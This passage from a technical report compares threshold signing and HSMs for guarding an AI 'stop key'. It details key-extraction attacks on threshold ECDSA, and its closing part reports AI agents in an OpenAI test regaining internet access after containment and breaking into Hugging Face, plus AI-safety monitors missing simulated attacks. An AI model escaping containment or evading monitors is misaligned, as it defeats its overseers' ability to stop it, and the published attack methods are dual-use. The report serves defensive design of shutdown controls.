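The first three protect the key, and most published attacks exploit programs that omitted one of them or checked it badly. The last two mostly protect against the stop being blocked.

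### Four attacks by a single signer

Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2024), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, describe four attacks that they reported to wallet companies in 2022 and 2023. In each, someone who controls one signer obtains the other signers' key shares, and so the whole key. All three researchers work for Fireblocks, which makes MPC wallets.

| Attack | Protocol | What was missing | Signatures needed | Do signatures fail? |
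|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by 1M Cuts | GG18 and GG20, as first published | Proof that the modulus has no small factors | About a million for each honest signer | Yes |
| Broken Record | Lindell17 | A halt after a failed signature | 256 | Yes |
| 6ix1een | GG18 and GG20, as revised in 2021 | The same modulus proof, and a sound range proof | 16 | No |
| Zero Proof | BitGo's own protocol | All zero-knowledge proofs | 1 | No |

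All the attacks except Broken Record recover a key share from its remainders when divided by smaller numbers. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, so anyone who learns those remainders can work out the number. If a signer's Paillier modulus has small prime factors, the other signers' replies can leak the remainders of their secrets when divided by those factors. Sixteen factors of 16 bits each are enough to recover a 256-bit share.

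In the original GG18 and GG20, the mask was as large as the modulus and hid the remainders. The attacker had to guess each one and see whether the signature came out valid, which is why the attack in Death by 1M Cuts takes so long. A 2021 revision of the protocols used a smaller mask to fix a different leak, which nobody had turned into a practical attack. With the smaller mask, the attacker could work out the remainder from the reply alone. If a program lacked the modulus proof, adopting the revision therefore reduced the number of signatures an attacker needed from a million to 16. Most programs had not adopted the revision.

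In the Broken Record attack, one signer sends a malformed message that produces a valid signature only if a particular bit of the other signer's share is 0. Each attempt reveals one bit. In his paper, Lindell told signers to stop permanently after an invalid signature, but Makriyannis and colleagues found no program that was safe from the attack. They tried it on their own account at the wallet company ZenGo and extracted the key after 256 signatures.

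Permanently halting signing would be dangerous for a stop key, because a saboteur could block every future stop by corrupting one message. Makriyannis and colleagues instead recommend another zero-knowledge proof, which lets the honest signer reject a malformed message before revealing anything.

BitGo used a simplified version of GG18 that left out every proof. The researchers extracted the key of their own BitGo account during the first round of the first signing session, before any signature existed, so no limit on how often a key may sign would have stopped them.

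### Forged proofs and a missing line

A program that includes the right proofs is still vulnerable if it checks them badly. In *New Key Extraction Attacks on Threshold ECDSA Implementations*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues describe three attacks, which they call TSSHOCK, that forge one of the supporting proofs in GG18 and GG20. This proof covers the numbers a signer supplies for use in other signers' range proofs. If those numbers are bad, the range proofs leak the secrets they are supposed to protect.

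The proof works like a series of coin tosses. A signer who is lying can answer each challenge with probability 1/2, so after 80 challenges the chance of getting away with it is 1 in 2⁸⁰. The three attacks defeat it in different ways:

- **α-shuffle:** The program derived the challenges by hashing a list of numbers, but joined the numbers ambiguously, much as "1, 23" and "12, 3" both become "123". A cheat could see the challenges first and then reinterpret the list to suit them.
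- **c-split:** To save time, the program replaced the series of yes-or-no challenges with one large challenge, which did not make cheating as unlikely as its size suggested.
- **c-guess:** The program used too few challenges. Verichains, the security company behind the research, found that one project had reduced them from 128 to 1.

Nine projects were vulnerable, including libraries from Binance and ING Bank. In eight of them, a single dishonest signer could extract the key, and the attack needed only one or two signatures in each of the nine. One of the nine had implemented CGGMP, a newer protocol, so choosing a newer protocol did not protect against careless encoding.

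Varlakov reports in *CGGMP21 Vulnerabilities Patched and Explained* that the instructions in the 2021 version of the CGGMP paper left out one of the checks a verifier must make on the Paillier modulus proof. The paper's security proof assumed this check, so programmers who followed the instructions exactly, including those at Varlakov's company, Dfns, wrote vulnerable code. The omission could allow a dishonest signer to extract the full private key, although Varlakov does not estimate how many signatures that would take. The 2024 version of the paper adds the check and several other missing ones.

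### Signing material prepared in advance

Most of the work in threshold ECDSA doesn't depend on the message, so the signers can do it beforehand. This produces a presignature, which contains shares of an unused nonce. When a message arrives, each signer needs to do only one short calculation. This is appealing for a stop key because a keyholder whose machine is normally offline could join a stop with a single exchange of messages.

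A presignature is safe to use only once. Suppose the group signs two messages with hashes 4 and 10, using the same nonce both times, so *u* is 5 and *r* is 3 in each. With the private key 7, the signatures are

s = 5 × (4 + 3 × 7) = 125, which leaves 4

s′ = 5 × (10 + 3 × 7) = 155, which leaves 1

An outsider can subtract one equation from the other. The signatures differ by 3 and the hashes by −6, so *u* is 3/(−6), which is 5 modulo 11. Substituting 5 for *u* in the first equation gives the private key, 7. In the FROST example, an attacker needed three signature shares to learn one keyholder's key share. Here, anyone who sees two finished signatures, including the owner of any chip that receives them, can compute the entire key.

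Well-designed software deletes each presignature when it is used, but restoring a backup can bring it back. Blockdaemon's *Presignatures*, part of the manual for a commercial signing product, tells operators to delete all presignatures either just before making a backup or when restoring one. A stop key's operators might restore a machine in a hurry during an emergency, so leaving presignatures out of backups is safer, as with FROST's nonces.

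Presignatures also make a flexible quorum difficult to support. If three keyholders share one presignature and any two can use it, a dishonest keyholder can sign one message with the second and another with the third without either noticing. Blockdaemon's product therefore makes each presignature for a fixed set of signers, all of whom must take part. A 3-of-7 group would need separate presignatures, and separate copies of the key shares, for each of its 35 possible quorums.

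Varlakov describes another danger, in systems where signers receive only the hash of a message. An attacker who has seen the public part of a presignature can ask them to sign a specially chosen hash, then convert the result into a valid signature on a different message. One such signature is enough to forge a stop command, even though the attacker never learns the key. No extra check in the protocol prevents this, so Dfns changed its software to reject presignatures when signers receive only a hash. Keyholders of a stop key should have the full command on their own machines anyway, and let those machines compute the hash.

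Presignatures are probably not worth the trouble for most groups. Blockdaemon says that signing without them takes a second or more when the machines are spread around the world, which is short compared with the time people need to read a command.

### Telling signers different things

*NEAR One Robust ECDSA* (2026), a review Trail of Bits completed in February, found ten problems in a threshold ECDSA scheme built for the NEAR blockchain. It rated two of them high severity because dishonest signers could extract the key by sending different information to different honest signers, which is called a split-view attack. The review also found that the software didn't wipe presignature data after use.

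Robust ECDSA, the scheme under review, avoids Paillier by using more signers. To tolerate *t* dishonest signers, it needs at least 2*t* + 1 in total. NEAR One's *Benchmarking models* (2026) used 13 signers to tolerate six dishonest ones, while a protocol based on oblivious transfer needed only seven. This makes the scheme a poor fit for a stop key, because a group that planned for two dishonest keyholders would need five to sign, but anyone with three shares could rebuild the key.

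One attack works with 3t + 2 signers and the other, which was new, with 2t + 3. In the first, *t* signers are dishonest and the remaining 2t + 2 can be split into two groups of t + 1. The dishonest signers join both groups, which brings each up to the 2t + 1 needed to sign. If the groups sign different messages with the same nonce, the key leaks. With two dishonest signers, the attacks need eight and seven participants, so inviting all seven keyholders to sign instead of the necessary five would have made the group less safe by allowing the second attack. According to the blog alinush, NEAR's live network was using only a different protocol, Cait-Sith, on 1 May 2026.

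DKLs23 has a split-view problem too, but a much milder one. Its designers claimed it was secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, given ideal building blocks. *On the Statistical vs. Computational Security of the DKLs23 Multiparty ECDSA Protocol* (Segev, 2026) shows that such an attacker could make honest signers finish with different valid signatures on the same message. The two signatures use independent nonces, so they don't reveal the key, and the second would have no effect on a chip that halts on the first. Segev also proves that the protocol is secure against attackers with realistic computing power, provided ECDSA itself is. The original claim holds if each signer sends one extra value in the third round.

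Asharov (2026), in *Revisiting DKLs Threshold ECDSA*, finds that the multiplication step in DKLs23 needs different parameters to reach the intended level of security. Fordefi's *Devious Transfer* reports a bug in Silence Laboratories' commercial implementation of DKLs23, which had been professionally audited. The bug let a signer extract the key while following the protocol, so no check for misbehaviour would have detected the extraction. Moving away from Paillier removes the risk of a malformed modulus, but not the risk of programming errors.

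### The THORChain theft

THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, keeps funds in vaults. The operators of the computers assigned to a vault share its key, and about two-thirds of them (12 out of 18) must take part in each signature. Anyone who deposits enough money as a bond can become an operator.

In May 2026 the network had five vaults and signed with GG20, using an adapted version of Binance's library. On 1 May a new account, which THORChain (2026) presumes was the thief's, started asking on the project's Discord server how to get a computer admitted. The thief's computer joined on 13 May with a bond of about 635,000 of the network's own coins, and the system assigned it to a vault at random. On 15 May the thief emptied that vault of about $10.7 million.

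The theft combined three flaws in the library:

1. It didn't verify that a Paillier modulus was the product of two primes. It checked the length, tried dividing by every prime below 1,000, and required a proof that no factor appeared twice. The thief's modulus had 17 small primes and one enormous one, and it passed all three tests.
2. The range proof didn't tie the number it covered to the number a signer had actually encrypted. The thief could therefore send an oversized number with a proof that looked valid.
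3. When honest signers proved that they had replied correctly, the proof leaked information about their masks.

The third of THORChain's three technical reports illustrates the last flaw with small numbers. The proof contains a public challenge multiplied by the mask, plus a random number to hide the product. If the challenge is 100, the mask is 46 and the random number is 35,000, the total is 39,600. Dividing by 100 gives 396, which reveals little about the mask. But if the random number is only 350, the total is 4,950, and dividing by 100 gives 49.5, which is close to 46. The library's random numbers were about 256 bits too short.

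THORChain still used the large masks of the original GG20, so the thief would normally have had to guess each remainder, with about a 1 in 131,000 chance of success per session. Because of the leak, the thief instead obtained a remainder from every other signer in every session the thief joined.

The thief's computer took part in the vault's routine signing for two days. According to THORChain's second report, the computer deliberately made 864 signing rounds fail, or about one every four minutes, after collecting the data it needed from each. The other operators' computers then tried again and leaked more data. Computers on the network often drop out for innocent reasons, so the failures brought only small penalties. Nobody was counting failures by operator, although one computer was causing far more than its share.

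Eventually the thief collected enough remainders to rebuild the whole vault key. THORChain's software won't sign a payment that would leave a vault short, but the thief could now sign without the software. Automatic checks detected the missing money within minutes and began halting the network, but too late to protect that vault.

In early commentary, Blockworks wrote that there had been no unusual traffic or failed transactions to investigate, but the 864 failures were already in the operators' logs.

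Binance had already fixed two of the flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024. THORChain had not adopted the fixes, because its team judged that none of the flaws was exploitable on its own and that changing cryptographic code was risky. In late 2025 the team checked its version against the Fireblocks attacks and TSSHOCK, and concluded that neither worked. It had also hired Silence Laboratories that November to build a replacement based on DKLs23, due in the first half of 2026, and didn't want to spend more effort on the old library. The team may have been right about each published attack, but it had no way to rule out an unpublished combination. Missing proofs are therefore reason enough to upgrade, even if nobody has shown how to exploit them.

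The repaired library requires both modulus proofs, Π-mod and Π-fac. Faking Π-mod for a malformed modulus would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts, or about 38,000 years at a trillion attempts a second.

### How far this carries over to a stop key

A THORChain vault signs thousands of transactions in a few days. A stop key might sign once a month, in a drill. If the same machines take part each time, the published attacks would take very different lengths of time against the two kinds of key considered earlier:

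| Signatures the attack needs | Stop key with monthly drills | Key that signs a weekly licence for each of a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | A week |
| 256 | 21 years | Under three minutes |
| 16 | 16 months | About ten seconds |
| 1 | The first drill | The first licence |

Infrequent signing therefore rules out the slowest attack and makes Broken Record impractical, but it gives little protection against 6ix1een and none against Zero Proof or most forms of TSSHOCK. Drills increase the danger, as does testing every quorum after a change of keyholders. In a 3-of-7 group, testing all 35 quorums requires each pair of keyholders to sign together five times.

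The table also assumes that attackers have to wait for signatures, but the THORChain thief did not. If a stop key's software automatically retries failed sessions, one drill could give an attacker hundreds of sessions. Keyholders should have to approve retries during a drill, and the software should record which machine caused each failure. With so few sessions, even three failures traced to one machine would stand out. In a real emergency, the group can leave that machine out and sign with others.

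Vetting the keyholders helps less than it might seem to, because malware on an honest keyholder's laptop can act as the dishonest signer in any of these attacks without the keyholder noticing. One infected laptop is then enough to extract the key, so a 3-of-7 rule protects it no better than a 1-of-7 rule. After the theft, Blockworks reported a debate over whether any threshold ECDSA scheme is robust enough for groups that anyone can join. A stop key's keyholders are instead known people with reputations to lose, but Blockworks also reported one researcher's view that nobody should use threshold ECDSA in live systems at all.

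The Fireblocks attacks (except Broken Record), TSSHOCK and the THORChain theft all relied on bad values that the attacker supplied while the group was creating or resharing its key. Malware that arrives later cannot use these attacks until the next resharing. The group should therefore use freshly installed machines whenever it creates or reshares the key. It can also have a second program, written by different people, check every modulus and its proofs, since these are not secret.

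Despite its risks, resharing makes any remainders an attacker has already collected useless, because they belong to the old shares. It can't help once the attacker has the whole key. THORChain learned of its loss within minutes because money moved, and it normally replaces its vault keys every few days. Someone who extracted a stop key could keep it for years without using it, and Petrie's chips can't switch to a new key.

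## Choosing an algorithm and judging how mature the tools are

A chip or server can check only signatures made with the algorithms its makers built in. Engineers can update a server's software, but keyholders of chips like Petrie's must use the built-in algorithm for as long as the chips are in service. An organisation should therefore settle which algorithms its receivers can check before it compares HSMs with threshold protocols.

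### What the receiver can check

Receivers verify a signature the same way whether an HSM or a group made it, so an organisation whose algorithm works with both designs can later change its custody arrangements without modifying any chips.

| Algorithm | Support in HSMs | Rounds of messages for a group to sign | Main difficulty for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Nearly universal | 1 | Someone usually has to be trusted to create the key |
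| ECDSA | Nearly universal | 3 or 4 in recent protocols, or 1 with a presignature | Complicated protocols, some of which have leaked keys |
| Ed25519 | Common in current models | 2, or 1 with nonces prepared in advance | Nonces need as much protection as key shares |
| BLS | Rare | 1 | Receivers need an unusual and demanding calculation |
| ML-DSA | Recent firmware from large makers, including Entrust and Thales | 1 to 29 per attempt | The protocols are very new |

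Ed25519, a widely used Schnorr-type scheme, is probably the best choice today for receivers that have not yet been designed. Many HSMs can sign with it, and so can FROST. FROST chooses its nonces differently from an ordinary Ed25519 signer, but receivers accept signatures from both. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) treats the two kinds of signature as interchangeable for that reason.

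A large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key for every algorithm in the table except ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 to resist such attacks. According to Brandão and Peralta, NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, although it may still permit them in combination with a resistant one. The smallest version of ML-DSA has a public key of 1.3 kilobytes and signatures of 2.4 kilobytes, both about 40 times the size of Ed25519's. The extra size hardly matters on a server, but it could matter in Petrie's design, which puts a separate signature checker in each of thousands of blocks on a chip.

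ML-DSA software is also young. *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein exploited two classes of bug in this software and recovered a working secret key in under a second on a laptop. He expects a quarter of ML-DSA libraries to have severe flaws when first released, and recommends using ML-DSA together with an older algorithm.

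For a stop key, that could mean requiring both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA signature on each stop command. A forger would then have to break both algorithms, but a failure in either signing system would block a stop. If each system works 95% of the time, independently of the other, the group can produce both signatures only 90.25% of the time. If the receiver accepted either signature, the group could issue a stop 99.75% of the time, but a forger would need to break only the weaker algorithm. An organisation that fears blocked stops more than forged ones might reasonably accept either signature.

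### One message from each keyholder

RSA and BLS are the easiest of these algorithms to share, because neither uses a nonce. An RSA signer raises a hash of the message to a secret power, modulo a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so the public modulus is 77, and the secret exponent is 13 and the hash is 4. The signature is 4¹³ modulo 77, which is 53. The receiver raises 53 to the public exponent, 7, modulo 77, and gets 4 back.

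To split the key, 13, a dealer makes it the constant term of a line, as in Shamir's method. Powers of this hash repeat every 15 steps, so the dealer works modulo 15. The line 13 + 4x gives keyholder 1 a share of 2 and keyholder 3 a share of 10. Their weights are 3/2 and −1/2, as before, but the keyholders can't divide by 2 without knowing the number 15, and anyone who knows it can work out the primes.

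Victor Shoup published a way round this in 2000. The coordinator doubles the weights to 3 and −1, which gives the square of the signature, and then corrects for the doubling:

1. Keyholder 1 sends 4², which is 16.
2. Keyholder 3 sends 4¹⁰, which leaves 67.
3. The coordinator calculates 16³ ÷ 67 (mod 77), which is 37, the square of the signature.
4. The fourth power of 37 is the signature to the power of 8, and the hash is the signature to the power of 7. The coordinator divides one by the other and gets 53.

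Larger groups need a multiplier larger than 2, but the correction works the same way. The main weakness is the dealer, who knows the primes and could keep the key. Keyholders can generate an RSA key jointly, but the protocols for this are much slower and more complicated than FROST's.

BLS, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, is simpler still. The signer converts the message into a point *P* on an elliptic curve and multiplies it by the private key. With the private key 7 from the earlier examples, keyholder 1 sends 10P and keyholder 3 sends 5P. The coordinator applies their weights:

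7 × 10P + 5 × 5P = 95P = 7P

The last step works because 11P is zero on this toy curve. The receiver checks the result with a pairing, a calculation on two curve points that lets it compare 7P with the public key without knowing the 7. Pairings take much more computing than the other checks in the table, and NIST has not standardised BLS.

ECDSA signers need several exchanges because they must multiply two shared secrets. In RSA and BLS, the key acts only on a value that anybody can calculate from the message, so a keyholder can answer without hearing from the others or knowing who they are. Any M answers are enough, so if a laptop fails partway through, the coordinator can use someone else's answer, whereas a FROST group would have to start again.

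### Signatures that a group may have to throw away

As in Schnorr, an ML-DSA signer starts by adding a random secret to the key multiplied by a challenge. But if the numbers in the result are too large, they reveal something about the key, so the signer discards the attempt and starts again. A signature takes four or five attempts on average. A single signer can do this in private, but a group has to decide whether to discard a result without any member seeing it.

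*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, describes a scheme in which each keyholder checks their own part. The key is the sum of many small pieces, and each piece goes to several keyholders. In a 2-of-3 group there are three pieces and everyone holds two, so any pair has all three. The number of pieces and the traffic grow quickly with the size of the group. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the quorum that needs the most traffic in a group of six sends about 525 kilobytes per keyholder per attempt. The worst case is about 6 megabytes with seven keyholders and 70 megabytes with eight. A 3-of-7 quorum needs only about 200 kilobytes, so it is feasible, although the published parameters stop at six keyholders.

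In the slowest test, four signers in Taipei, Virginia and London took 751 milliseconds for a single attempt. The parameters are chosen so that at least half of attempts should succeed, so a finished signature could take about 1.5 seconds on average. The scheme can also split an existing ML-DSA key, though this reduces security by 7 to 12 bits. An organisation could therefore start with a key in an HSM and split it later, if the HSM allows the key to be exported.

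In *Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, the group instead does the check jointly on secret-shared numbers. This works for any number of signers, but more than half of those taking part must be honest. As with Robust ECDSA, signing therefore takes more keyholders than rebuilding the key does. Each attempt takes 16 rounds, or 29 if the group wants to save bandwidth. With 15 signers, running eight attempts at once reduces the expected total from 81 rounds to 19. Bienstock and colleagues warn that their prototype is for research only, and they have not evaluated whether it leaks secrets through side channels.

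*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) does part of the check before the message arrives. The group prepares nonces in advance and keeps the 31.7% that will pass this part whatever the message is. Signing then takes one round if a trusted hardware enclave coordinates it, or two if most of the signers are honest.

| Scheme | Signers | Rounds per attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Reported time per attempt |
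|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | Up to 6 | 3 | At least 1 in 2 | 0.5 to 12 ms of computing; 27 to 751 ms between cities |
| Bienstock and colleagues | Any number | 16 or 29, plus preparation | About 1 in 4 or 5 | 6 to 343 ms of computing for 3 to 63 signers |
| Kao and Chang | Any number | 1 or 2, plus preparation | 31.7% of prepared nonces are usable | A few milliseconds of computing |

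*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes another design and reports times of 4 to 194 milliseconds for 2 to 32 signers. In the enclave version, a quorum of three out of five needed 3.2 attempts on average.

Researchers broke TALUS twice this summer. In July, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that someone who only watched the key-generation messages of the version without an enclave could calculate every key share. Watching one signature was also enough to get the key. In August, *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) showed that a later version was also vulnerable. A dishonest coordinator with M − 1 keyholders could use one nonce with two different quorums, subtract one response from the other and recover the key.

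Kao and Chang's revised version of TALUS requires a new key after about 16,000 signatures. A stop key with monthly drills would never reach that limit. A key that signs a weekly licence for each of a million chips would reach it in under three hours, which rules TALUS out for chips with a fixed key. These schemes are all recent, so an organisation that needs ML-DSA now should keep the key in an HSM.

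### What a certificate covers

Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, have kept their signing keys in HSMs since the 1990s. Browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed on rules that require these HSMs to be certified to at least level 3 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, or to an equivalent standard.

FIPS 140-3, the current edition, has four levels. Level 1 requires correct algorithms but little physical protection, and level 2 also requires that tampering leave evidence. At level 3 a device must also erase its secrets if someone opens it and must identify each operator individually. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that use abnormal temperatures or voltages. An independent laboratory tests the device, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificate. No comparable certification exists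 for a threshold group, whose security depends on several people's computers.

A FIPS certificate covers specific hardware running specific firmware in an approved configuration. When a maker fixes a flaw, the new firmware may need to be certified again, and until it is, the owner must choose between the certified version and the repaired one. The standard doesn't require a quorum for signing, so a certified hardware security module (HSM) can be set up to let one person use the stop key. The tests also miss some flaws, such as the one the EUCLEAK attack exploited in FIPS-certified devices.

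Most importantly, certification doesn't cover what the device signs. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates even though the signing keys were in HSMs. The intruder didn't need to extract a key because staff had left keys active and the HSMs signed any request that arrived over the network. An HSM holding a stop key would be vulnerable in the same way if its keyholders left their cards in.

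### Where threshold signing stands

FROST's specification, RFC 9591, is an informational document from the Crypto Forum Research Group, not an internet standard. It gives programmers a common reference and test values, but it doesn't certify their programs. The code audits by NCC Group and Least Authority come closest to certification. They examined whether the protocol's code was sound, which a FIPS laboratory would not do for FROST because NIST hasn't approved any threshold signing protocol. But each audit covers one version of one set of programs, and nobody has to repeat it when the code changes.

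NIST's own work is at an early stage. Its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022. In January 2026 it published Brandão and Peralta's call for threshold schemes, which requests reference material and doesn't commit NIST to a standard. Teams first submit a short preview and give a talk. They then submit a package, which must include a full specification, open-source code, test results, a list of relevant patents and a proof that the scheme withstands dishonest participants. The public can then examine the package.

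By 20 November, NIST had listed 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended in October. They include FROST and several other Schnorr schemes, at least six kinds of threshold ECDSA, a BLS scheme, and the ML-DSA schemes of Celi et al., Bienstock et al. and Kao et al. The Celi and Kao teams reported patents or patent applications that may apply to their schemes. NIST originally planned to receive complete packages by 19 October 2026 and publish a first report in about 2027. It has since said that it will confirm the package deadlines only after the third round of talks, so the report may slip too. An organisation choosing a protocol in the next year or two will have to do so without a NIST recommendation.

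### Threshold signing for domain names

Researchers at NIC Chile, which runs the .cl domain, built a threshold scheme to replace a card-activated HSM in the domain name system. *Poor Man's Hardware Security Module (pmHSM)* (Cifuentes, Hevia and colleagues, 2016) describes the system, which splits a signing key among ordinary, inexpensive computers. It uses PKCS #11, the standard interface between programs and HSMs, so existing signing software can use the group of computers as if it were an HSM.

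The first version sent every request through a central component, and if that failed, nobody could sign. Cifuentes, Hevia and Bustos-Jiménez (2016) described in a talk how they had removed that component. The program that needs a signature now contacts the computers directly, which also makes signing faster. The same change would suit a stop key, which should not depend on one coordinator.

Hugo Salgado of NIC Chile wanted to use threshold signatures for the DNS root as well. He argued on a mailing list that holders of a split root key could sign remotely and send their pieces of the signature to a central place, without a key ceremony. In the same discussion, he said the technique was certainly in use in laboratories and tests, but he was not sure whether any live domain used it (Salgado-Hernández, 2018, *DNSSEC threshold signatures idea*). NIC Chile's researchers kept developing the software,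 and *Presenting our Distributed HSM and DNS-Tools* (Bustos-Jiménez and Salgado, 2020) showed a later version, while IANA continued to use HSMs.

*Securing DNSSEC Keys via Threshold ECDSA From Generic MPC* (Dalskov, Keller and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to protect the keys that sign internet domain records. Many domain owners pay a company to run their domains and give it the signing key, so anyone who breaks into the company can sign false records. The paper's method divides an ECDSA key so that no operator ever has all of it. It turns protocols for joint arithmetic into protocols for joint signing, and users can choose among these according to how much they trust the operators. One option uses three servers and assumes that no two of them collude. That may be reasonable for companies under contract to the domain's owner, but it would be a weak assumption for a stop key that a government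 or a saboteur might want.

Shrishak presented *Multi-operator DNSSEC signing system* at an ICANN meeting in 2020. No live domain appears to have adopted the system. Both projects automate signing between servers, so neither tested whether people in different places would read a command, agree to it and sign in time.

### A threshold key in daily use

The best evidence that a threshold key can last for years is drand, a public random number service. The League of Entropy, a group of companies and universities, has run it since 2019. Each member's server holds a share of a BLS key. At fixed intervals, more than half of the servers must together sign the next message in a sequence, and a hash of the signature becomes the random number. Nobody can predict the number without controlling that many servers.

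Drand's main network started in 2020 and signs every 30 seconds, or about a million times a year. Members have joined and left since then, and the others have reshared the key without changing its public half. Independent organisations have therefore repeatedly performed the operations that a stop key's keyholders would need, on a working system. However, drand's servers sign automatically, without a person deciding whether to sign. Its record is therefore evidence about the cryptography and the servers, but little evidence about whether human keyholders would respond.

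In 2023, drand opened a faster network, and its developers then found that its method of converting messages into curve points didn't follow the published standard. Within months, they replaced the network with one that had a new key. Users only had to change their settings, but no one could have corrected a million chips with the old key and the faulty conversion built in.

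## How long each design takes to produce a signed stop

Drand's servers can sign every 30 seconds because they don't wait for people. In either design, a stop command has to wait for people to read it, and perhaps to wake up first, which takes far longer than the cryptography.

### From alarm to halt

| Stage | What has to happen | Does the choice of design affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the alarm | Staff rule out a false alarm | No |
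| Deciding | Someone with authority orders a stop | No |
| Reaching a quorum | Someone contacts M keyholders who can take part | Yes, because only some of them may be near an HSM |
| Travelling or logging in | Keyholders get to the HSM or to their own computers | Yes, often by hours |
| Signing | Keyholders approve the command and the equipment signs it | Yes, usually by minutes |
| Delivering the command | The signed command reaches every receiver | No |
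| Checking that it worked | Staff confirm that the systems have halted | No |

None of this starts until someone or something notices a problem. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

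### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

The Hugging Face break-in shows how long confirmation can take without a deadline. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a computer scanning the company's research network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test in which AI agents were using a software-package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day, eight days after the alert.

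The final stage, checking, also failed. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI began to contain them only after investigating a new alert on 19 July. On 27 June, staff had traced the activity correctly but misjudged how serious it was, so a stop key would not have helped then.

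For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The monitoring system may take up to 30 minutes to send the alert, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

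That post dates from 26 August. OpenAI also replied to House Democrats who had asked, among other things, when it had fully stopped the agent. The reply referred them to the post, according to Rep. Greg Casar's follow-up letter. OpenAI also told them that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar called the reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released its logs.

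The useful part of OpenAI's rule is that doubt leads to a pause. Keyholders could do the same by signing unless staff rule out a real incident within 30 minutes. But then anyone who can stage a convincing false alarm can cause a stop. That risk may be acceptable for a training run, but not for a model that a hospital depends on.

### How quickly a card ceremony can happen

IANA's normal policy of 30 days' notice doesn't apply in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) says its procedures can restore essential operations, including signing, within 48 hours. If IANA has lost the root key, it will hold a ceremony within 48 hours "if possible" and otherwise generate an interim key. The root can wait that long because Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures when the loss was discovered. The jammed safe in 2020 delayed a ceremony by four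 days, twice the plan's 48 hours.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) explains what staff do if the officers can't attend. They choose another date if the existing signatures will last until then. If not, they open the officers' deposit boxes themselves, as in 2020. If neither site is usable, they generate a temporary key in an HSM somewhere else.

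These measures keep the domain name system running by bypassing the officers or replacing the key. Neither would be much use for a stop key. If staff can bypass the keyholders in an emergency, they can forge a stop by declaring an emergency, and chips like Petrie's would ignore a signature from a temporary key.

Once everyone is in the room, signing still takes a couple of hours. IANA scheduled three hours for its ceremony of 12 February 2025 and kept the next day free in case of trouble. The names of the published log files give the times:

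| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since scheduled start |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Scheduled start | 0 |
| 22:26 | HSM's audit log begins | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 23:03 | First signing log begins | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| 23:10 | Second signing log begins | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 23:13 | Third signing log begins | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The August 2026 ceremony also reached its first signature after about two hours. IANA had other business in February, including replacing two officers, so a ceremony held only to sign a stop could be shorter. But opening safes, comparing serial numbers and starting the signing computer from known software take up much of the time. If keyholders skip those checks, they can't be sure nobody has tampered with the equipment.

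### A second or two of computing

Threshold signing has no comparable setup, because the keyholders' computers only have to exchange a few messages. If a message takes 0.15 seconds to travel between continents, one round, there and back, takes 0.3 seconds. FROST's two rounds would then take 0.6 seconds, and a threshold ECDSA protocol with four rounds would take 1.2 seconds. The calculations add little time for a small group.

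Measured times are similar. In the figures given earlier, threshold ECDSA, ML-DSA and ROAST took from under a second to a few seconds, even with signers on different continents. An HSM that keyholders have already unlocked is at least as fast, since it doesn't wait for messages.

If the whole response takes an hour, two seconds of signing is about 0.06% of it. Preparing nonces in advance saves a FROST group about 0.3 seconds, too little to justify the risk of storing them. An organisation that wants faster stops would do better to spend its money on reaching people faster.

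### How THORChain halted its network

After the theft of 15 May 2026, THORChain's automatic checks acted before its operators tried to halt the network. Each operator's computer compares a vault's actual balance with its expected balance and reports a problem if more than 1% is missing. When over 66% of the computers report the same problem, the network stops trading on the affected blockchain.

People had two further ways to intervene. Any one operator could pause trading for 720 blocks, or about an hour, and others could each add an hour. Any three operators could vote for a halt with no time limit, although four could then overturn it and five could reinstate it. THORChain gives block numbers for the votes, and at 720 blocks an hour, each block takes about five seconds.

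| When | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes after the theft | Computers found money missing on several blockchains | Automatic checks |
| Within about 52 minutes of the theft | Signing and trading had stopped on six blockchains | Automatic checks |
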